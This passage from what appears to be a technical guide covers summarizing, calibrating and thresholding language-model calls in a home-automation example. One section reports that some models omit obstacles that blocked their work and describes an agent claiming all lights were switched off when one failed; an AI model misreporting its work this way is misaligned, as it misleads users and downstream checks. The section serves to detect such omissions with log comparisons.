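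           - whether each one works now
           - what the user has already tried
           - any heat, smoke or burning smell
Length:    at most 60 words, with lights that don't work first
Missing:   write "not stated" if the message doesn't contain a fact.
           Don't suggest a cause unless the user gives one, and then
           write "user suspects".
```

A good reply would be "The lamp by the sofa won't come on, though the app shows it as on. The user has tried another socket. The desk lamp flickered last week but has worked since the bulb was changed. The user didn't say whether there was any heat, smoke or burning smell."

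The request specifies the user's own words because the first call doesn't have the option definitions. If the first call replaced the user's phrase "the reading lamp" with "study desk lamp", it would be choosing a light without the list or a `none` option. The second call would receive that choice as if the user had made it.

The instruction to write "not stated" matters most for the burning smell. Without it, the model can leave the smell out, and then the summary doesn't show whether the model checked for it. The model can also write "no burning smell", which the user never said. A program that treats a missing fact as a "no" could put a dangerous lamp at the end of the repair queue.

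The code has to check the length, since models often exceeded length limits in Verma's tests. Cutting the reply off at 60 words may remove the deciding fact. Putting the broken lights first makes that less likely, and retrying with the actual word count in the error message is even safer.

Two readers may need separate summaries. The repair service needs to know which lamp failed and what the user tried, while the person who answers complaints may need to know that the user has been waiting since Monday. A single summary for both will be longer and will give each reader details meant for the other.

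The program may not need a summary at all. The fault report above is only 39 words long, so the matching call could receive all of it. At Jev's release price, sending it even a 2,000-token ticket would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. The model that writes the summary also has to read the full text, so at equal prices a summary can save money only if at least two later calls use it.

### Extracting named fields

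When the developer knows in advance which facts the next step needs, the call can return named fields instead of prose:

```
{
  "lights": [
    { "words_used": "the lamp by the sofa",
      "works_now":  "no",
      "evidence":   "the lamp by the sofa won't come on at all" },
    { "words_used": "The desk lamp",
      "works_now":  "yes",
      "evidence":   "it's been fine since I changed the bulb" }
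  ],
  "burning_smell": "not_stated"
}
```

The schema permits only `yes`, `no` and `not_stated` for `works_now` and `burning_smell`, so filling in these fields is much like answering a matching call. The code can count the lights that don't work, pass only "the lamp by the sofa" to the next call, and ask the user for more information when the count is zero. It can also check that each piece of evidence appears word for word in the report. The code couldn't do any of this with a paragraph of prose unless another model read it first.

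Every field needs an option for missing information. If a schema requires a `cause` and the user didn't give one, the model has to make one up, just as a forced choice makes it pick a light when none fits.

Fields give the developer a particular place to look for each error. If `works_now` is wrong in 8% of a sample, the developer knows which instruction to rewrite. But fields don't guarantee accurate contents, as the invoice test by Shapiro and colleagues suggested.

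A list of fields keeps only what the developer anticipated. If no field fits "Please don't ring the bell, the baby sleeps until four", the repair service won't see it. An `other` field can hold such remarks, but it is free text again, and in a message from a stranger it may contain an attacker's instructions. Prose is better when a person will read the result, or when the order of events or the reasons behind a decision matter. A handover note about a fault that three technicians have already tried to fix would lose a lot as a list of fields.

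### When agents condense their own context

An agent that works for a long time fills its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many agents respond with *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the earlier text and the summary replaces it. When the window fills again, the next summary covers the new text and the previous summary.

The losses add up over the rounds. If a fact has a 95% chance of being kept in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of being kept through ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The model also has to choose what to keep before it has processed the later documents. A name in the twelfth document may look irrelevant until it appears again in the seven-hundredth.

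Zhang and colleagues compared a compaction agent with systems that keep the full text outside the model's context. In one test, models answered 150 questions that each required facts from several documents. Every question came with 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all. A second test asked multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens long. These are the percentages of correct answers:

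| System | Documents, GPT-5 | Documents, Qwen3-Coder | Code, GPT-5 | Code, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Compaction agent | 70.5 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| Text in a variable, code only | 88.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Text in a variable, code and model calls | 91.3 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 94.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 40.0 |

OpenCode is a coding agent that can search files. The models alone scored zero on the documents because the input was far too long for them, so compaction helped a lot. But with GPT-5, the three systems in the table that could go back to the original documents beat compaction by at least 17 points. Another agent, which retrieved documents with a keyword search, scored only 51.0, so access to the originals isn't enough by itself.

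Part of the 17-point gap probably comes from the choice of model. To save money, the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries and GPT-5 only for the final answer. They report no such substitution for Qwen3-Coder, where the gap between compaction and the two variable-based systems was 7 to 8 points. That is about ten questions out of 150, which could be chance. OpenCode's 20-point lead is harder to explain by chance, but a coding agent differs from a compaction agent in more than how it treats old text.

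On the code questions with GPT-5, compaction did as well as keeping the text in a variable without model calls, and with Qwen3-Coder it beat OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues argue that compaction suits tasks where the agent can safely forget some early details, and fails when the answer depends on details throughout the text.

Compaction wasn't reliably cheaper either, because a model has to read every document once to summarize it. With GPT-5, it cost an average of $0.57 per document question, compared with $0.44 for the code-only system and $0.99 for the one that also called a model. With Qwen3-Coder, it cost $8.98, more than ten times as much as either alternative.

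The agent can instead keep the full text and use a short description only to find it again. In SPA, the secure agent system described earlier, Girrens and Wang store each result with a note of its fields, the purpose of the step that produced it and what the result stands for. When a later request arrives, the planning model uses these notes to select a result, and the program fetches the complete value. In tests with several requests in a row, SPA retrieved the stored result that a later request needed in 95.4% of cases where it was available, or 89.9% with the information flow checks switched on.

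A bad description can make this system miss a stored result, but the result itself stays intact. The planner also writes the description before the step runs, so it can't add invented details from a document it hasn't read. The home program could similarly store the fault report and pass its number along with the summary. If the summary contains "not stated" where the next step needs a fact, the program can open the original report.

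SPA also gives a summary the same low level of trust as the text it came from. A summary of a malicious email can still contain the attacker's bank account number, even if its wording is neutral.

### Reports that leave out a problem

An agent's account of its own work is also a summary, based on a log of commands, error messages and files that the user will probably never open.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two of the company's tests, both models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes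 that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

These are among the strongest public models, so a developer can't expect the fault to disappear with the next upgrade. Instructions do help. OpenAI reports that the ones it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

In the home program, an agent might be asked to switch off all four lights before the family leaves. The hall light doesn't respond, but the agent reports "Lights switched off for departure". A later call reads this report, decides that the house is ready and switches on the alarm. The later call has the same incomplete information whether the agent hid the failure or thought it unimportant.

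The program can require a `not_completed` field in every report and compare it with the log:

```
failed   = steps in log whose status is "error" and that no later step repaired
reported = report["not_completed"]

if any step in failed is missing from reported:
    reject(report)
```

This check is ordinary code and doesn't depend on a second model's judgement, but it detects only failures that leave an error in the log. If the agent skipped the hall light, the program has to compare the log with the original task or, better, read each light's current state.

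### Tracing each claim to the source

For most summaries no such log exists, and the only thing to compare them with is the source text. One way is to trace every claim back to a passage:

1. Split the summary into single claims, such as "the user tried another socket".
2. Have the model give a quotation from the source for each claim.
3. Check in code that the quotation appears in the source.
4. Ask a matching call whether the quotation supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

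The model might support "the lamp by the sofa has a broken switch" by quoting "the lamp by the sofa won't come on at all". The quotation is genuine, so step 3 passes, but it doesn't mention a switch, so step 4 should catch the invention. A version that takes less compute checks only that every number and proper name in the summary also occurs in the source. This catches an invented order number, but it may also reject a correct total that the model calculated.

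Step 4 also makes mistakes, and these matter when most claims are supported. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the call catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the supported ones. It then flags 18 unsupported claims and 49 supported ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. If the program discards every flagged claim, it will delete more supported claims than unsupported ones and leave some summaries with too little detail.

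Tracing also doesn't reveal omissions. "Lamp not working" has a source passage, and so does a quotation taken out of context. "The desk lamp was flickering last week" is in the report, but a summary containing only this claim would send the repair service to the wrong room.

### Asking both texts the same questions

To find omissions in a summary, the developer can write a few questions whose answers the next step depends on and have a model answer them twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The two calls must be separate, or the model could use the source to fill gaps in the summary.

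| Question | Answer from the report | Answer from "Lamp not working" |
|---|---|---|
| Which light doesn't work now? | the lamp by the sofa | a lamp, not stated which |
| Does the desk lamp work? | yes | not stated |
| What has the user tried? | another socket | not stated |
| Is there a burning smell? | not stated | not stated |

The first three rows show what the summary lost. In the fourth row, "not stated" is correct for both texts. If the answer from the report were "not stated" and the answer from the summary were "no", the summary would have added information that isn't in the report.

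Questions that a model writes from the summary cover what the summary contains, so they find additions but miss most omissions, while questions written from the source do the opposite. Questions based on the decision the summary will be used for are usually the most useful. If the repair service knows which lamp is dead, for example, it hardly matters that the summary leaves out the flickering.

The possible answers must include "not stated". Otherwise, a model that reads "Lamp not working" may guess the living room lamp because people usually mean that one. If it gives the same answer from the full report, the check passes by luck. The checking call may also misread a sentence in the source the same way the summarizing call did, particularly if both use the same model.

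### Comparing the decisions

If the summary is used for only one decision, the developer can test whether summarizing changes that decision. The program runs the matching call on both the full text and the summary, with the same options and instructions, and records where the answers differ.

Suppose the answers differ for 18 of 200 fault reports. A person reads those 18 and finds that the full text led to the right light in 13, the summary in 3 and neither in 2. Using summaries therefore gives ten fewer right answers in 200, a drop of 5 percentage points. The 13 reports are also the best guide to what the request for a summary should include. If nine of them mention a light's position and their summaries don't, the developer can add a line to the request asking for the position.

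In the three cases where the summary did better, it may have left out distracting remarks. Some differences may also come from variation between calls, which the developer can measure by sending the full text twice, as in the two-call test for option names.

This comparison measures only the errors the summary introduces, not the accuracy of the whole program, because two equal answers may both be wrong. It also covers only one decision. A summary could always lead to the right light but omit every mention of a burning smell, and the comparison would show no difference until somebody added a question about urgency.

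A live program can't compare the summary-based answer with the full-text answer for every report, because if it could send the full text each time, it wouldn't need the summary. Checking a regular sample is enough to detect when the summary request has stopped working, for instance after a change of model. If the source is too long for a single call, there is no full-text answer to compare with. Either a person has to decide a few cases by reading the original, or the program can keep the text in a variable and let a model search it, as in the system by Zhang and colleagues.

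## Deciding when to act on an answer

A program that has received an option and a confidence value still has to decide whether to use the option. The usual rule compares the confidence with a threshold:

```
light, confidence = ask_model(phrase, context, lights, or_else = "none")

if confidence >= threshold:          act_on(light)
else if the user can answer now:     ask_user()
else if a stronger model is ready:   escalate(phrase)
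else:                                stop_and_log(phrase)
```

The threshold calculation for the lights gave 0.80. That figure is only right if the model is correct about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80, which isn't true of many models. The developer has to check how often the model is correct at that confidence on real answers.

### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose the developer labels ten logged commands and sorts them by confidence, which here means the probability of the chosen option:

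| Phrase | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "the hall light" | 0.99 | right |
| "the living room ceiling light" | 0.97 | right |
| "the desk lamp" | 0.96 | right |
| "the lamp by the sofa" | 0.94 | right |
| "the lantern" | 0.89 | wrong |
| "the tall one" | 0.80 | right |
| "the reading lamp" | 0.75 | wrong |
| "the living room light" | 0.60 | right |
| "the small one" | 0.55 | wrong |
| "the other one" | 0.45 | wrong |

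*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from the actual share of right answers. The developer divides the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

```
calibration error = Σ over groups  (answers in group / all answers)
                                   × | average confidence − share right |

top five:      | 0.95 − 0.80 | = 0.15
bottom five:   | 0.63 − 0.40 | = 0.23

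calibration error = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.19
```

This model is overconfident in both groups. The result depends on how the answers are grouped, and putting each of the ten answers in its own group would give 0.34. Rafe and Das used ten groups of equal size, which is reasonable for 600 requests but not for ten.

*Coverage* is the share of answers the program acts on, and *risk* is the share of those that are wrong. For a threshold t:

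```
coverage(t) = answers with confidence ≥ t / all answers
risk(t)     = wrong answers with confidence ≥ t / answers with confidence ≥ t
```

| Threshold | Acted on | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| none | 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program acts on six answers with an average confidence of 0.925, so the developer would expect a risk of about 7%. The measured risk is 17%, because the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence for "the lantern", a nickname that nobody added to the definition.

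A threshold can still be useful with a badly calibrated model if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875.

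A model can be well calibrated and still rank its answers badly, or the other way around. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5. Its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, squaring every confidence in the table would change the calibration error but not the order, so the developer could still reach the same combinations of coverage and risk by moving the threshold.

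A developer who calculates the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake would do needs well-calibrated confidence scores, but one who chooses it using labelled answers mainly needs scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### Where the confidence comes from

A program can get a confidence value from the option probabilities, from a number the model writes in its reply, or from how often repeated calls agree.

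Option probabilities take the least computation to use when the model provides them, but some models put nearly all the probability on one option whether they are right or not. Rafe and Das found that Gemma-4-31B's token probability for the top option was at least 0.999 in 78% of the workflow decisions and 96% of the CLINC-150 requests. On the workflow set, the token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.244, compared with 0.106 for the probabilities the model wrote in its replies.

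For Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, token probabilities had the lower error on the workflow set, at 0.061 compared with 0.126 for written probabilities. At a risk of 5%, a program could act on 42% of the decisions with the token probabilities and on 4% with the written ones. Rafe and Das cite earlier studies that are also divided. One found that models are usually overconfident when they state their confidence in words, and another found that stated confidence can still be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences.

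*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with those GPT-6 Astra wrote when both models judged which of two texts was better. Depending on the test, 12% to 21% of Jev's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6 Astra's. A high threshold would therefore stop a smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's errors, although GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors overall.

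Li and colleagues found that ranking answers by Jev's own confidence value or by its top probability gives almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.96 or more on three tests, so either value can be used for a threshold.

### Agreement across repeated calls

If a program asks the same question ten times and gets `living_floor_lamp` in eight replies, it can treat 0.8 as the confidence. This works only if the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, a setting usually called temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model returns nearly the same reply every time, so agreement means very little.

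Ye and colleagues tested this idea on function calls, in which a model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it. They used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. For each request, they took one reply at temperature 0 as the answer and drew ten more at temperature 1. They then sorted the ten replies into groups and calculated the entropy, which is 0 when all replies are in one group and rises as they spread out:

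```
entropy = − Σ over groups  p(group) × log p(group)
```

The result depends on which replies count as the same. In one comparison, using one model and one set of tasks, grouping replies by exact match gave an AUC of 0.75. Grouping them by meaning, with a second model judging whether two replies implied each other, gave 0.60 and added hours of processing. The researchers say this is because two function calls are equivalent when they pass the same values to the same function, and a model trained on ordinary sentences doesn't check for that. For example, `dim(hall_light, 20)` and `dim(hall_light, 80)` look almost identical but have very different effects.

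Exact matching also wrongly treats two calls as different when they list the same arguments in a different order. Parsing the calls and comparing their contents raised the average AUC over the eight models from 0.72 to 0.74. Summing the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the single temperature-0 reply reached 0.76 and required no extra replies. Asking each model whether its answer was correct, with the sampled replies as hints, reached 0.68.

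Repeating the call adds little here because the replies hardly vary. The average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary factual questions. With the temperature raised to 1.5 or with 30 replies, repeated calls did as well as a single reply on requests that the available functions could satisfy, but still did worse when the test included requests that none of them could.

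In a matching call, grouping repeated replies is easy because two option names are either the same or different. If the model answers without reasoning first, the program can often read the option probabilities directly, whereas ten random replies give only a rough estimate of them. Repeated calls are more useful when the service returns only text or the model reasons before answering. A model that reasons first may give one option a probability near 1 by the time it writes the name, even if a second run would reach a different option.

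A usable confidence value, whatever its source, can prevent many errors. When Ye and colleagues discarded the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks and from 79% to 86% on the hardest.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct confidence. It divides the model's raw scores by one number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The constant τ does the same in a typed decision head. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. To fit T, the developer tries many values on labelled answers and keeps the one that gives the right options the highest average log probability. Scaling never changes the chosen option, so accuracy stays the same.

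Rafe and Das prove that a program can change the temperature from T to T′ without the raw scores, by raising each probability to the power T/T′ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model at T = 1 gives the four lights probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. For T′ = 2, the program takes the square roots, which are 0.949, 0.245, 0.173 and 0.100, and divides them by their sum of 1.467. The new probabilities are 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07.

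A fitted temperature belongs to the conditions under which the developer fitted it, and the length of the list is one of them. Imagine that the right option has a raw score of 6 and every other option has 0. The right option's probability is then

| Number of options | T = 1 | T = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

With five options, the higher temperature makes a very confident model less confident, but with 150, the small probabilities of the 149 wrong options add up to nearly 1 and leave very little for the right one.

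Kev-9B comes with a stored temperature of 2.30, which its developers fitted on questions with few options. On CLINC-150, which has 150 options, its calibration error was 0.051 at a temperature of 1 and 0.377 at the stored value. The model was right for 85% of these requests, so its average confidence at the stored value was probably below 0.5. A program that required a confidence of 0.80 before acting would have rejected many correct answers. A temperature fitted on other CLINC-150 requests reduced the error to 0.046.

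Calibration also varies by task. Jev's calibration error was 0.033 on the workflow set and 0.032 on CLINC-150, but 0.251 on four sets of social science questions combined. Fitting a separate temperature for each of the four sets reduced the combined error to 0.038. That figure overstates the improvement, because overconfidence on one set cancels underconfidence on another. Measured separately, the four sets still had errors between 0.048 and 0.084.

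On the same questions, every decision model was wrong on at least 20% of even the tenth of answers it was most confident about. Temperature scaling can lower the confidence of such answers to match their accuracy, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model's confidence doesn't already do so.

### Confidence that ranks errors the wrong way

A conflict between an option's name and its definition can reverse the ranking of answers by confidence. Azizi and colleagues measured this on the three public tasks described earlier. With the right names, laya-typed-decisions' confidence had an AUC of 0.81. When they put each definition next to the name of a different class, the AUC fell to 0.24, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. A program with a threshold would have tended to act on the wrong answers and send the right ones for review. VON, whose input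 doesn't include the names, had an AUC of 0.81 in both conditions.

This test was extreme because every name was wrong, so a developer would notice that no threshold gave an acceptable risk. One misleading name among twenty good ones is harder to notice. The model could wrongly choose the desk lamp that moved to the bedroom but kept its old name, and do so with high confidence, while the figures for the whole list look fine. The developer should run the two-call test and correct the names before choosing a threshold.

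The input can also make a model highly confident in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that Jev's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on pairs of texts in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The lowest threshold that meets a risk target gives the most coverage. A developer can find it in four steps:

1. Collect labelled requests of the kind the program will receive, and divide them at random into two parts.
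2. On the first part, calculate the risk at every threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the risk is within the target, such as 5%.
4. Apply this threshold to the second part, without changing it, and record the coverage and risk there.

Step 4 is necessary because the chosen threshold depends partly on luck. In the table of ten answers, a threshold of 0.90 gives a risk of zero, but that is based on only four answers. By the usual 95% standard, four right answers out of four are compatible with a true error rate of up to 53%. It takes 59 answers, all of them right, to bring that upper limit below 5%.

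Rafe and Das followed this procedure with a target risk of 5%. On CLINC-150, the threshold for Jev gave a coverage of 0.93 and a risk of 0.049 on requests that weren't used to choose it. The upper limit on the risk was 0.066, so the true risk could still have been above the target. On the workflow set, coverage was only 0.17, and the measured risk of 0.058 was itself above the target. Kev-9B's coverage on that set was 0.12 when the threshold was chosen on the test answers themselves, but only 0.02 when it was chosen on separate data.

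A program can sometimes act by itself on far more answers from one model than from another that is equally accurate. Jev and Qwen3.6-27B both got about 73% of the workflow decisions right, but the program could act on more of them with Qwen's option probabilities (41%, at a risk of 0.049). Jev's rounding of its probabilities to two decimals doesn't appear to explain the gap, because rounding Qwen's the same way made no difference.

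These CLINC-150 figures cover only valid requests. As the earlier results showed, such a threshold can still let many out-of-scope requests through.

### Turning a target into a guarantee

*Learn-then-Test* is a method that chooses a threshold with a known chance of failure. Rafe and Das applied it to the same 5% target like this:

```
for each of 50 thresholds fixed in advance:
    n = number of labelled answers the threshold accepts
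    k = number of wrong answers among them
    p = chance of k or fewer errors in n answers
        if the true error rate were 5%
    the threshold passes if p ≤ 0.10 / 50

use the lowest threshold that passes
```

If p is very small, the threshold accepted so few wrong answers that a true error rate of 5% or more is hard to believe. The developer accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Trying 50 thresholds gives 50 chances to pass by luck, so the method divides the 10% by 50, and each threshold has to meet a limit of 0.002. (Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction.)

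The limit is stricter than allowing errors in 5% of the accepted answers. A threshold that accepts 300 answers passes with at most four errors, although 5% would be 15. If it accepts only 122, all of them must be right.

This is why the guarantee reduces coverage so much. On CLINC-150, Jev's coverage fell from 0.93 to 0.528, so the program would act on 317 of the 600 requests instead of nearly 560. About three of those 317 answers were wrong, a risk of 0.009. On the workflow set, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.083.

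Many models did worse. Kev-9B got no guaranteed coverage on either set. Neither did Gemma-4-31B with its token probabilities, because nearly all its answers had a confidence close to 1 and no threshold could separate them. With its written probabilities, Gemma had a coverage of 0.507 on CLINC-150. More labelled data would help, because a threshold that accepts more labelled answers can pass with a larger share of errors among them.

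The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the two must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. This assumption fails when the family buys a fifth lamp, a guest who speaks differently moves in, or the provider replaces the model, and it never holds for messages from someone trying to cause an error.

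Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average over all accepted requests. A program could keep its overall risk below 5% and still get a third of the requests for the hall light wrong, if those requests are rare. If one kind of mistake is much worse than the others, the developer should measure the risk of that mistake separately.

Few households will ever label enough commands to use Learn-then-Test, and being asked "Which light?" is only a small inconvenience for them. A company that pays invoices automatically has the labelled data and a reason to want the guarantee.

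### When escalation pays

In the formula given earlier for a pair of models, A = A₁ + e × d, the gain in accuracy over the first model alone is the share of requests escalated (e) times the second model's lead in accuracy on those requests (d). This holds because requests that are not escalated contribute the same number of right answers as before, while escalated requests contribute the second model's right answers instead of the first model's.

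The same count shows when the pair is more accurate than the second model alone. The program uses the first model's answers only for the requests it doesn't pass to the second, so the first model has to be more accurate than the second on those requests.

In the earlier example from CLINC-150, where this-that-model-1.0 passed a quarter of the requests to Jev, the pair scored 0.927. That is eight more right answers out of 600 than Jev gave alone. Rafe and Das put the difference between −0.7 and 2.8 points, so the pair may be no more accurate than Jev. The benefit is the price, which was 0.43 of Jev's. If all requests cost about the same, the relative cost is

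```
cost of the pair / cost of the second model = c₁ / c₂ + e
```

where c₁ and c₂ are the two models' costs per request. Here that is about 0.18 + 0.25. For Kev-9B, which escalated 56% of its requests and cost about half as much as Jev, it is 0.52 + 0.56 = 1.08. This explains why that pair cost more than Jev alone. A developer can make this calculation with a small sample before building anything.

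Escalation can be more attractive when the second model is more expensive. When this-that-model-1.0 passed 30% of requests to Gemma-4-31B, the pair matched Gemma's accuracy of 0.942 for 10.8 cents per thousand requests, instead of 29 cents for Gemma alone. The median response time was still 0.15 seconds, but the slowest 5% of requests took more than a second because they went through both models.

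### A test with a judge

Li and colleagues studied escalating from Jev to GPT-6 Astra when judging the output of other language models. In most cases, the judge had to choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, which is a matching call with two options. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as Jev, so the cost of calling Jev first hardly mattered.

The program showed each pair to Jev in both orders and averaged the confidence. The researchers fixed the threshold before seeing any results on the test pairs. On 1,610 new pairs, the program escalated 31% to GPT-6, was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The cost is above 31%, presumably because GPT-6 reasons for longer about difficult pairs.

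The average combines two very different escalation rates. The program escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 65% on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, mathematics and code. On JudgeBench, Jev alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6, and escalation made up 94% of that difference. GPT-6 must therefore have been about 17 points more accurate than Jev on the escalated pairs.

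The researchers then ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, where Jev was 14 points behind. They labelled 100 pairs from each source to set the thresholds. The program matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. A developer therefore can't assume that savings on one kind of work will carry over to another.

These thresholds came from a cautious rule. Accuracy measured on 100 labels is uncertain at any threshold, so the rule uses the low end of the plausible range instead of the measured value. According to Li and colleagues, this cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%, and to less than 1% when each kind of work had its own threshold. Ye and colleagues argue that separate thresholds are generally impractical because requests of different kinds arrive mixed together. That objection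 is fair for an agent that writes all sorts of function calls, but in a program with three matching calls, the code determines which call it makes, so each can have its own threshold.

Escalation fails when the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, because d is then close to zero. Li and colleagues found that every language model they tested as a judge of prose without a reference answer was confident but hardly better than guessing. They also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Those errors would never have reached the second model anyway, because Jev was confident about them.

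### Guarantees in databases

Database systems apply the same ideas to thousands of rows at once. In LOTUS, the system described in *Semantic Operators*, a semantic filter can use a small model for the easy rows and the reference model for the rest. The developer sets targets for *precision*, the share of returned rows that belong in the result, and *recall*, the share of rows belonging in the result that the filter returns. The filter then works like this:

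1. The small model gives every row a score for how likely it is to satisfy the condition.
2. The reference model labels a sample of the rows.
3. From this sample, LOTUS calculates an upper threshold that meets the precision target and a lower one that meets the recall target.
4. LOTUS accepts rows with scores at or above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one. The reference model decides the rows in between.

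Suppose the home program searches 1,000 logged phrases for complaints. If 120 phrases score above the upper threshold and 700 below the lower one, the reference model only has to label the other 180, plus any phrases it labelled for the sample.

The developer chooses δ, and the filter meets its targets with probability 1 − δ. The LOTUS tests used targets of 0.9 and a δ of 0.2, which allows one run in five to miss a target. With these settings, a fact-checking program ran 1.7 times as fast as the version without such shortcuts and kept 99.8% of that version's accuracy.

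The guarantee covers quality but not savings. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes a task of finding police and court documents about the same incident. BARGAIN, a refined version of the threshold method, scored pairs by embedding similarity and still had to send around 80% of them to the language model, because a single embedding of a long document doesn't represent the date, place and officers precisely enough. The paper's method extracts such details and compares them first, and it cost about half as much as BARGAIN on average over six datasets.

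A query with several filters needs a guarantee for the final result, since two filters that each keep 90% of the right rows may together keep only 81%. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets one target for the whole query and divides the permitted error between the filters. If one filter makes almost no mistakes, another is allowed more and can use a cheaper model. On average, the system ran 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier ones.

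All these guarantees compare the result with a reference. In LOTUS, the reference is the output of the expensive method, called the gold algorithm. Zeighami and colleagues define the true answer to a join as the set of pairs that the language model accepts. If the model wrongly accepts a pair, that pair counts as correct, and a system that returns it loses no precision.

Suppose a filter returns 100 rows and exactly meets its precision target of 0.9, meaning the reference model would also have accepted 90 of them. If the reference model is wrong about one in five of the rows it accepts, only about 72 of those 90 belong in the result, but the guarantee still holds because it only covers agreement with the reference model.

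Sanmartino and colleagues checked their reference against human labels on 15 queries. The two agreed closely, but some results that met the targets when scored against the reference narrowly missed them when scored against the human labels. Their system can also use human labels as the reference, and they recommend this when mistakes would be serious.

The same limit applies to a matching call whose labels come from a stronger model. In the workflow set used by Rafe and Das, for example, a language model produced the reference answers. Jev's guaranteed coverage of 0.083 on that set therefore bounds how often Jev disagrees with that model. Nobody has measured how often either model is wrong.

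## Testing a matching call before and after release

To measure how often a matching call is wrong, a developer needs a list of phrases with correct answers that people, not another model, have agreed on. The developer tests the call on this list before release and again after every change.

### Collecting and labelling phrases

The test phrases should come from the people who will use the program. Before release, the developer can point at each light and ask each family member what they would call it. The family shouldn't see the option names first, because someone who has just read `study_desk_lamp` will probably say "study desk lamp". After release, the developer can take real phrases from the log.

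The test list also needs phrases that fit several lights and phrases that fit none. For some of the phrases that fit none, a developer can name lights found only in another house, much as Kasnesis and colleagues sometimes requested a device at one site that only the other site had.

Two people then label each phrase separately. They get the same context and options as the model, and they can also answer "several fit" or "none fits". If they choose different lights, the phrase is probably ambiguous, and the program should ask the user a question.

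Even careful test sets contain faults. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. They wrote 315 groups of similar questions and had four people answer one question from each. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. They then audited the other 251 and dropped 115 more because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar problems. When a model's answer doesn't match the label for a phrase, the developer should therefore check the label before changing the prompt.

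As with thresholds, the developer should keep part of the list of test phrases for a final check. Definitions rewritten many times to suit the same phrases will do better on those phrases than on new ones. Tang and Zheng reviewed early papers on typed decision models and found at least seven that made design choices after seeing evaluation results. One paper redesigned its inputs several times and raised its main measure from 0.576 to 0.797. Some of that gain may be real, but measuring how much would require new data.

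### Reading the errors

Suppose the home program's test has 200 phrases:

| Kind of phrase | Example | Phrases | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a light | "the hall light" | 80 | 79 |
| Describes a light | "the lamp by the sofa" | 60 | 54 |
| Fits several lights | "the living room light" | 30 | 18 |
| Fits none | "the bedroom lamp" | 30 | 21 |

The overall score is 172 out of 200, or 86%, but that figure depends on a mix of phrases that the developer chose. If the log shows that 85% of real commands name a light, 10% describe one, 3% fit several and 2% fit none, the expected score is 96%:

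```
0.85 × 0.988  +  0.10 × 0.90  +  0.03 × 0.60  +  0.02 × 0.70  =  0.96
```

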